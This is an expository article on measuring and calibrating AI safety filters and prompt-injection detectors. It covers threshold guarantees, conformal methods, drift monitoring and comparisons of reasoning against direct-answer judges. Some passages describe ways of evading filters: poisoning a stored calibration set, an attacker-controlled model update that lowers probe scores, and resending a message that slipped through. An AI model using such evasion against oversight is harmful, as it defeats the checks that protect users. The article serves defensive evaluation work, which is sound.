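The stored set also has to be secure. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts has ten prompts above it. When Shire and Kim planted ten high-scoring harmful prompts in the set, those became the ten above the threshold, and the new threshold was so high that the probe caught under 2% of harmful prompts.

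### False alarms in surveillance video

Changing the threshold doesn't help if a detector's scores no longer rank positive cases above negative ones. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) audited detectors that learn what normal footage from a camera looks like and flag frames that differ from it. He combined four public image models with four sets of surveillance footage, and tested each detector on footage from its own set and from the other three. The average AUROC was 0.704 on the same set and 0.499 on a different one, which is no better than guessing.

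When set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames, the detectors raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. Random guessing at the same catch rate would raise about 32,400 if nearly all of the hour's 36,000 frames were normal. The detectors' median was 26,406 on the same set and 32,456 on a different one.

Rashidi set each threshold on the footage he was testing, so these figures show the false alarms that come with a 90% catch rate even after the operator has picked the right threshold for the new camera. They don't measure how far an old threshold drifts. Counting every frame as a separate alarm exaggerates the number of incidents, because a guard would treat a run of flagged frames as one. But with almost nine frames in ten flagged, the alarm would hardly ever stop. The audit used simple detectors, and ones trained end to end on video might do better.

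### Guaranteeing a catch rate from calibration data

If future harmful messages resemble the ones testers already have, testers can choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The simplest choice is the lowest score in a calibration set of *n* independent harmful examples.

Let *q* be the score below which the lowest-scoring 0.1% of all harmful messages fall. A threshold at or below *q* catches at least 99.9% of harmful messages. The lowest calibration score is above *q* only if all *n* examples score above *q*, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at 2,995 examples, close to the 3,000 that the rule of three gives. The same calculation gives the sample sizes for other catch rates.

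| Catch rate to guarantee | Examples for 95% confidence | Examples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These are minimum sizes. With fewer examples, the only threshold sure to meet the target is one that flags everything. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, for the equivalent problem, that if a threshold set at the most extreme score can't guarantee the target, no threshold set at another score in the sample can.

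With more examples, testers can allow some misses. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the general rule. If the threshold allows *m* misses among the *n* examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds a limit α is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

and testers use the largest *m* that keeps this sum below 5%. For a 99.9% catch rate, one miss takes about 4,700 examples and ten misses about 17,000. The extra examples reduce false alarms. A threshold at the lowest of 2,995 scores has an average true miss rate of 0.033%, three times stricter than the target. With 17,000 examples and ten misses, the average is 0.065%, so the threshold can be higher.

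Many testers skip this margin and pick the threshold that gives exactly the permitted error rate on the calibration set. Tong and colleagues simulated this practice 1,000 times with a limit of 5%, and the true error rate exceeded the limit in about half of the simulations.

As in comparisons at a matched catch rate, one harmless message mislabeled "harmful" can greatly lower the threshold. This doesn't reduce the catch rate, but it may greatly increase false alarms. When testers know how often the labels are wrong, *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a different rank. With the lowest-score rule, testers can also recheck labels, starting with the lowest-scoring message, until they reach one that really is harmful.

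### Conformal risk control

A related method needs only 999 examples for a 0.1% miss rate, but its guarantee is weaker. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for any kind of error that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The steps for a filter's misses are as follows.

1. Choose the highest acceptable average miss rate, α.
2. Score *n* harmful examples that the developers did not use in training.
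3. For each possible threshold, count the misses *m* and add one, as if the next harmful message were certain to get through.
4. Use the highest threshold for which (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than α.

With 999 examples and α at 0.1%, no misses are allowed, so the threshold is again the lowest score. The next harmful message is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lowest and getting through.

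That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the testers might have drawn. An operator who sets the threshold once and then screens millions of messages with it gets the true miss rate for a single set, which may be higher. With 999 examples, the chance that this rate exceeds 0.1% is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. The 2,995 examples reduce that chance to 5%.

Conformal risk control is more useful when an error can be partial. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of each tumour that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%. A safety team could similarly limit the share of harmful passages that a filter misses in a long conversation.

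The method can fail badly for measures such as precision, which may go up or down as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that some control is still possible if the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds considered.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. This gives a guarantee with a stated confidence, like the one from 2,995 examples.

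1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, assume that its true miss rate is above α and calculate the chance of seeing so few misses. This is the *p*-value.
3. Start with the lowest threshold, which is the safest, and move up the list as long as the *p*-value is at most 5%.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the one before it.

With 2,995 examples and α at 0.1%, a threshold with no misses has a *p*-value just under 5% and passes. One miss raises the *p*-value to about 20%, so the test stops there. If the thresholds on the list are close enough together, the result is nearly the same as setting the threshold at the lowest score.

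The fixed order matters because the more thresholds are tested, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Without it, testers need a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% chance of error by the number of candidate thresholds. With 100 candidates, a threshold with no misses would need 7,598 examples to pass instead of 2,995.

A tutorial from MAPIE, a Python library for such guarantees, shows the drawback of the correction. The target in the tutorial, *Comparing FWER methods for risk control in binary classification*, is a catch rate of at least 80% with 70% confidence.

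| Method | Threshold chosen | Catch rate on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.535 | 83.0% |
| Bonferroni | 0.396 or lower | about 88% |

The naive threshold, chosen to match the 80% target on the calibration set, reached 80.6% on new data, but there was no guarantee that it would meet the target. The lower threshold also meets the target, but it flags more messages than it needs to.

For a single filter with one threshold, the ranked-score rule is simpler than Learn then Test and just as good. Learn then Test is worth the extra effort for a cascade with two thresholds, or for an operator who wants to guarantee both a catch rate and a false alarm rate, because it can test combinations of settings against several limits.

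### When future attacks differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and future harmful messages come from the same source, as if the calibration examples had been picked at random from a pool of both. The ranked-score rule and Learn then Test also assume that the examples are independent.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used Learn then Test to set thresholds for a system that detects cars by laser scanner, with a limit on the share of wrong detections it accepts. Some thresholds set in clear weather broke the limit in rain, although AUROC did not fall. That result treats every frame as independent, but frames from one drive are very similar. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither dataset was large enough to show that any limit they needed was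 met. A calibration set of 2,995 rewordings of a few dozen attacks has the same weakness, because rewordings of one attack are not independent either.

Even if new kinds of attack make up a small share of harmful messages, they can push a filter's miss rate far above a strict guaranteed limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the filter misses exactly that share of harmful messages like those in the calibration set. If 2% of later harmful messages use a new disguise and the filter misses half of those, its overall miss rate is 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Testers can give more weight to calibration examples of a kind that has become more common, but they can't do this for a kind that the set doesn't contain.

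Adaptive attackers look for such cases. Even if an attacker's first 1,000 attempts were independent draws from the calibration distribution, a filter with a 99.9% catch rate would have a 63% chance of missing at least one. The attacker can then resend or share that message, and the filter will miss it every time. The guarantee applies only to the original mix of messages, which the attacker changes by reusing the one that got through.

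A version of conformal risk control for adversaries scores each calibration example by its worst result over a defined set of alterations. This works for a set such as all images that differ from the original by less than a certain amount per pixel. Nobody can list all the ways to reword or disguise a request, so for text the guarantee covers only the alterations the testers thought of.

A filter that reads activations also loses its guarantee when the model is updated, even if the attacks stay the same. The operator can restore the guarantee by running the same calibration examples through the new model, scoring them again, and choosing the threshold from the new scores.

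### What monitoring can detect

Operators see what a filter flags but rarely learn what it missed, because attackers who get through have no reason to report it. Operators can still detect large changes in false alarms from the flag rate. After the Mistral base model's update, for example, an operator would have seen the flag rate on ordinary traffic rise about fifteenfold.

Flagged messages reveal much less about misses than about false alarms. Filter B, set to a 99% catch rate, flags 10,980 of every million messages when 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If its catch rate halves, it flags 10,485. If the catch rate stays the same and people send half as many harmful messages, it flags 10,490. Reviewers who check every flag find 495 harmful messages in both cases, so they can't tell whether the filter is missing more harmful messages or people are sending fewer.

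Reading a random sample of unflagged messages can separate the two, but only if the failure is large. With B at 99%, about 1 unflagged message in 99,000 is harmful, and reviewers would have to read roughly 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the catch rate has halved, they would need to read only about 5,900 for the same chance. This assumes that reviewers can recognize a disguised request. Sampling messages that score just below the threshold finds misses faster, but it doesn't find attacks that score very low.

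Known examples are a better check after an update. Shire and Kim defined damage as a false alarm rate that at least doubled or halved, and compared several checks over 156 combinations of model update, prompt set and layer. One check compared how many stored benign prompts the filter flagged before and after the update. It found 94% of the damaged combinations and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC found 2% of the damaged combinations.

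Benign prompts can't show whether the filter still catches each kind of attack. In another experiment, the researchers acted as an attacker who controlled the update and tried to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompt. They succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without setting off either the AUROC check or a check on benign scores. A further check, using a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, detected all three successes. However, the researchers designed it after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

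Sets of that size can detect a drop of ten percentage points but not a drop from 99.9% to 99%, which would add about one miss in 99 prompts. They also contain only known attacks. To look for new ones, operators have to keep paying people to attack the filter as it currently runs, and add whatever gets through to the stored set.

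## When has the choice of measure changed the verdict on a safety filter?

One safety filter can beat another on AUROC but lose to it at a catch rate of 99%. Published comparisons contain similar reversals. One Gemini probe, for example, missed very few attacks but came fifteenth of sixteen on weighted error. It helps to know the cause of a reversal, because some disappear with a different threshold or more data, while others mean that each filter is better for a different job.

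### Five causes of a reversal

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing curves | Each filter is better over part of the ROC plot | Compare the filters at several matched catch rates or false alarm rates |
| A badly set threshold | One filter's default threshold suits it much worse than the other's | Use measures that need no default threshold |
| The base rate | Accuracy, precision and F1 change with the share of harmful examples | Recalculate them at the service's base rate |
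| The mix of test sets | Each filter is better on some sets, so the average depends on their weights | Compare results set by set, then change the weights |
| Noise | There are too few examples or training runs to rank the filters | Calculate paired intervals and repeat the training |

Measures can disagree for several reasons at once. AUROC and the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, so the base rate can't explain a disagreement between them.

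### Reasoning before deciding

Some filters built on language models output a verdict immediately, while others write out their reasoning first. *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, tested the same models both ways on two tasks. The safety task was to judge whether a user's prompt or another model's response was unsafe, using nine test sets. The hallucination task was to judge whether an answer stuck to the document it was based on, using six test sets.

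The researchers tested five general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1), and three fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 safety classifier and two sizes of Lynx, a hallucination detector. They gave the reasoning models an empty reasoning block to make them answer directly.

In both modes, they stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict and read off the probabilities of the two possible words. For the safety task, the score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "Safe" and "Unsafe". Accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5 on this score. These are the averages for the fine-tuned safety classifier, weighted by the size of each test set:

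| Measure | With reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Catch rate at 0.1% false alarms | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Catch rate at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Catch rate at 3% false alarms | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Catch rate at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning gave higher accuracy, but direct answers caught more at a 1% false alarm rate, so whether to turn reasoning on depends on the measure. The advantage of direct answers at that rate is unlikely to be noise, because it appeared on all nine test sets.

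Accuracy is the only measure in the table on which reasoning scores better, and the only one that depends on the threshold of 0.5. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. The published rates imply that about 31% of the examples in that set are harmful. If both thresholds were reset to give 5% false alarms, accuracy would be about 83% with reasoning and 89% without. Reasoning appeared better on this set because the default threshold was a poor fit for direct answers.

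Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained filters on the same collection of examples as the safety classifier and found no advantage for reasoning. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81.4 whether it learned to reason first or only to give the label. A much smaller classifier that never reasons scored 82.9, against 82.1 for a published reasoning filter. Although these two scores were close, the small classifier caught far more at a strict limit on false alarms. It has a different architecture, so that gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

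### How reasoning produces confident mistakes

When the safety classifier reasoned before answering, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Answering directly produced more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to be less confident.

To see how this happens, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each token and asked for a verdict. In one example, the score of a safe prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Average scores for false alarms also rose steadily in every setting they plotted. Those averages had to end high because they only include messages that ended up as false alarms. They show how the model becomes confident in a mistake, but not that reasoning raises the scores of benign messages in general.

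Reasoning removed many false alarms. Without it, the general Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples at the default threshold. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new ones, leaving 453.

Only the order of the scores matters, so extreme scores are a problem only when confident false alarms are mixed in with the harmful messages that the model correctly flags. Suppose that 90% of harmful messages and 2% of benign ones score close to 1, and the rest score close to 0, with each group in random order. This filter is good at the default threshold. But under a 1% limit on false alarms, it can flag only half of the high-scoring messages, so the catch rate falls to 45%.

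XSTest is a set of responses that includes many harmless ones that look harmful. Using reasoning and the default threshold, the safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses in this set, with a false alarm rate of 17.9%. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 2.6% using reasoning, compared with 89.7% when it answered directly.

The way of scoring can also decide which mode looks better. In a separate test, the researchers asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These are its average catch rates at 1% false alarms:

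| Source of the score | With reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

The two kinds of score ranked messages similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But the model's stated confidence took only a limited range of values, so many messages probably tied near the top. On several test sets, no threshold on stated confidence caught anything within the 1% limit.

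### Where the two modes cross

*Reasoning's Razor* concludes that reasoning does better than direct answers once an operator can accept more false alarms. Its tables support this for hallucinations but not for safety. Each pair in the table below gives the average catch rate with reasoning, then with direct answers.

| Task and model | At 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 15% | Where reasoning overtakes |
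|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 | not reported | not by 5% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 | not reported | not by 5% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1 / 36.1 | 57.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 78.1 | level at 15% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 | 84.8 / 77.4 | just below 3% |
| Hallucination, smaller Lynx | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 | 77.9 / 71.6 | about 3.7% |
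| Hallucination, K2-Think | 53.3 / 54.4 | 68.2 / 69.6 | 86.8 / 81.5 | between 5% and 15% |

For hallucinations, the average catch rates with and without reasoning cross by a false alarm rate of 15% in eight of the ten models, so no change of threshold would make one mode better everywhere. For safety, no model's average catch rate is higher with reasoning at any false alarm rate in the tables. Reasoning does overtake on individual datasets. For example, it moves ahead with the fine-tuned safety classifier on the WildGuard responses at a false alarm rate between 3% and 5%.

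The averages for the larger Lynx, which show no crossing, are doubtful. On one of its six test sets, the published AUROCs and catch rates are identical to the smaller model's, which looks like a copying error.

The curves cross at catch rates far below what an operator guarding against catastrophic misuse would want. For the smaller Lynx, they cross at about 56%. The highest average in the tables is 86.8%, so the averages can't show which mode would have fewer false alarms at a 95% catch rate, let alone 99%.

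Catch rates do reach 95% on a few test sets. On questions about Covid, the smaller Lynx caught more at a 1% false alarm rate with direct answers (68.8%) than with reasoning (57.4%). But to catch 95%, it needed a false alarm rate of about 4% with reasoning and about 14.5% with direct answers. So on this set, reasoning would be the better choice for a first stage that has to catch nearly everything. With the larger Lynx, the two modes differ by only 1.25 percentage points at false alarm rates of 5% and 15%, probably one answer out of 80, and a different mode leads at each rate.

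Reasoning also may not stay ahead beyond the range of the tables. In the invented example above, a tenth of harmful messages and nearly all benign ones score close to 0. To catch 95% of harmful messages, the operator would have to flag half of those low-scoring messages too, which would raise the false alarm rate to 51%. Confident misses are as damaging at very high catch rates as confident false alarms are at very low false alarm rates. QwQ-32B's scores had longer tails with reasoning for both safe and unsafe examples, so a second crossing is quite possible. Testers would need to report false alarm rates at catch rates of 95% and 99% to find out.

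### Combining the two modes

The researchers also averaged each example's scores from the direct-answer and reasoning modes. On the Covid questions, at a 1% false alarm rate, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% with direct answers, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. They report that the average matched or beat the better mode across the hallucination sets.

The gains were much smaller for safety. At a 1% false alarm rate, the average caught between 3.1 percentage points less and 1.3 points more than direct answers across the five general models. Its accuracy was never more than about one point below the better mode's. An operator who already runs reasoning can add a direct answer with little extra compute, but one who only cares about results at 1% false alarms could use direct answers alone and save most of the compute.

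Another remedy was to tell the model to flag a message only if it was at least 90% certain. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, this instruction raised its catch rate on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false alarm rate. Answering directly, without reasoning, still worked better overall.

### Prompt-injection detectors

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared detectors for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in text that an AI system reads. The simplest detector uses the words and word pairs in a prompt. Another uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The strongest are two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, fine-tuned as classifiers. Some versions add a score from hand-written rules that check for signs of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

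Akinrele and Gowda trained each detector three times, on different selections of 694 prompts, and averaged the results. The table shows which detector did best on each measure. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes.

| Test set | AUROC | Macro-F1 | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | DeBERTa, 0.986 | RoBERTa, 0.954 | DeBERTa, 74% | RoBERTa + rules, 96% | RoBERTa, 98% |
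| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | RoBERTa, 0.868 | DeBERTa, 0.753 | RoBERTa + rules, 46% | RoBERTa + rules, 59% | RoBERTa + rules, 63% |
| Attacks and benign lookalikes | Words, 0.923 | Words, 0.808 | DeBERTa, 35% | DeBERTa, 60% | Words, 75% |
| Standard injection benchmark | RoBERTa, 0.840 | Embeddings + rules, 0.730 | RoBERTa + rules, 12% | RoBERTa + rules, 32% | RoBERTa + rules, 48% |

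The leader changes with the measure on every test set, but the causes differ.

On the first set, noise could explain most of the changes. The set has only 40 benign prompts, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.5% and a 1% limit allows none. The result at 1% depends on the highest-scoring benign prompt. At a 5% limit, RoBERTa with rules leads DeBERTa by 1.5 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 109 attacks.

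On the second set, the threshold seems to be the cause. RoBERTa with rules beats DeBERTa on AUROC and at all three false alarm rates, and loses only on macro-F1, by 0.003. Macro-F1 depends on a threshold, which Akinrele and Gowda chose on 149 validation prompts from the training sources. If both thresholds were reset to give 10% false alarms, macro-F1 would be about 0.76 for RoBERTa with rules and 0.74 for DeBERTa. The base rate may have contributed, because the best threshold for macro-F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts. That share was 72% in the validation set and 50% in the test set.

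On the third set, the average curves of DeBERTa and the word-based detector cross at a false alarm rate of about 7%, but noise could easily have produced the crossing. At a 5% false alarm rate, DeBERTa leads by less than 6 percentage points, and its catch rate has a standard deviation of 37 points over only three training runs.

The fourth set is the largest, with 1,993 attacks and as many benign prompts. The embedding detector with rules leads on macro-F1, although RoBERTa beats it on AUROC and at all three false alarm rates. RoBERTa's threshold was again badly placed, giving an accuracy of 67.7% when a threshold allowing 10% false alarms would have given 68.6%. But the embedding detector with rules reached 73.1%, so the threshold explains the whole gap only if RoBERTa's accuracy is considerably higher at false alarm rates above 10%. RoBERTa's higher AUROC makes that likely, but the embedding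 detector could also overtake it at those rates.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration, meaning scores that don't match real probabilities, explains why some detectors rank prompts well overall but catch little at a 1% false alarm rate. They suggest testing temperature scaling, a standard correction. Poor calibration can explain a bad macro-F1, since an old threshold may not suit new data, but it can't explain a low catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Temperature scaling wouldn't raise that catch rate, because it keeps a two-class filter's scores in the same order.

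### How the mix of test sets can pick the winner

The same study included LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector that Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain. Here is how its catch rate at 5% false alarms compares with that of the embedding detector on the three sets from new sources:

| Test set | Attacks | LLM Guard | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 20.6% | 41.5% |
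| Attacks and benign lookalikes | 339 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 1,993 | 33.3% | 23.6% |
| Average, weighted by number of attacks | | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Average, each set weighted equally | | 18.1% | 24.9% |

The embedding detector does better on average if each test set counts equally, but LLM Guard does better if each set is weighted by its number of attacks, because nearly three quarters of the attacks come from the one set where it is better. Neither average is right in general, because the size of a public test set is unrelated to how common such attacks are in a particular service.

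The choice of benign examples can also change the verdict. Akinrele and Gowda added keyword flags for typical attack phrases to the word-based detector. The flags raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.74 on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, so a developer who tested only on that set would have kept them. But they lowered its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.78 on the set whose benign prompts deliberately contain attack vocabulary.

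### A comparison in which the order held

Different measures sometimes give the same verdict. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) ran four public safety classifiers on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts.

| Filter | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
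| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

Both measures rank the filters in the same order, but AUROC makes the differences look much smaller. WildGuard's AUROC is 0.004 higher than Llama Guard 3's, but at 1% false alarms WildGuard missed about 3 harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed about 46. ShieldGemma missed 70% of the harmful prompts despite a respectable AUROC of 0.939. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends always reporting a catch rate at a low false alarm rate alongside AUROC, and stating which benign examples were used.

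WildGuard also leads at a catch rate of 99%. Its false alarm rate there is at most 1%, since it catches 99.6% with 1% false alarms, while each of the others has a false alarm rate above 1%. The prompts were single messages in plain English, so the test doesn't show whether WildGuard would still lead against disguised attacks.

Many published comparisons don't allow this check. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 filters, including commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon, and reported only catch rate, false alarm rate and F1. Many of the commercial services return a verdict without a score, so testers can't adjust them to the same catch rate.
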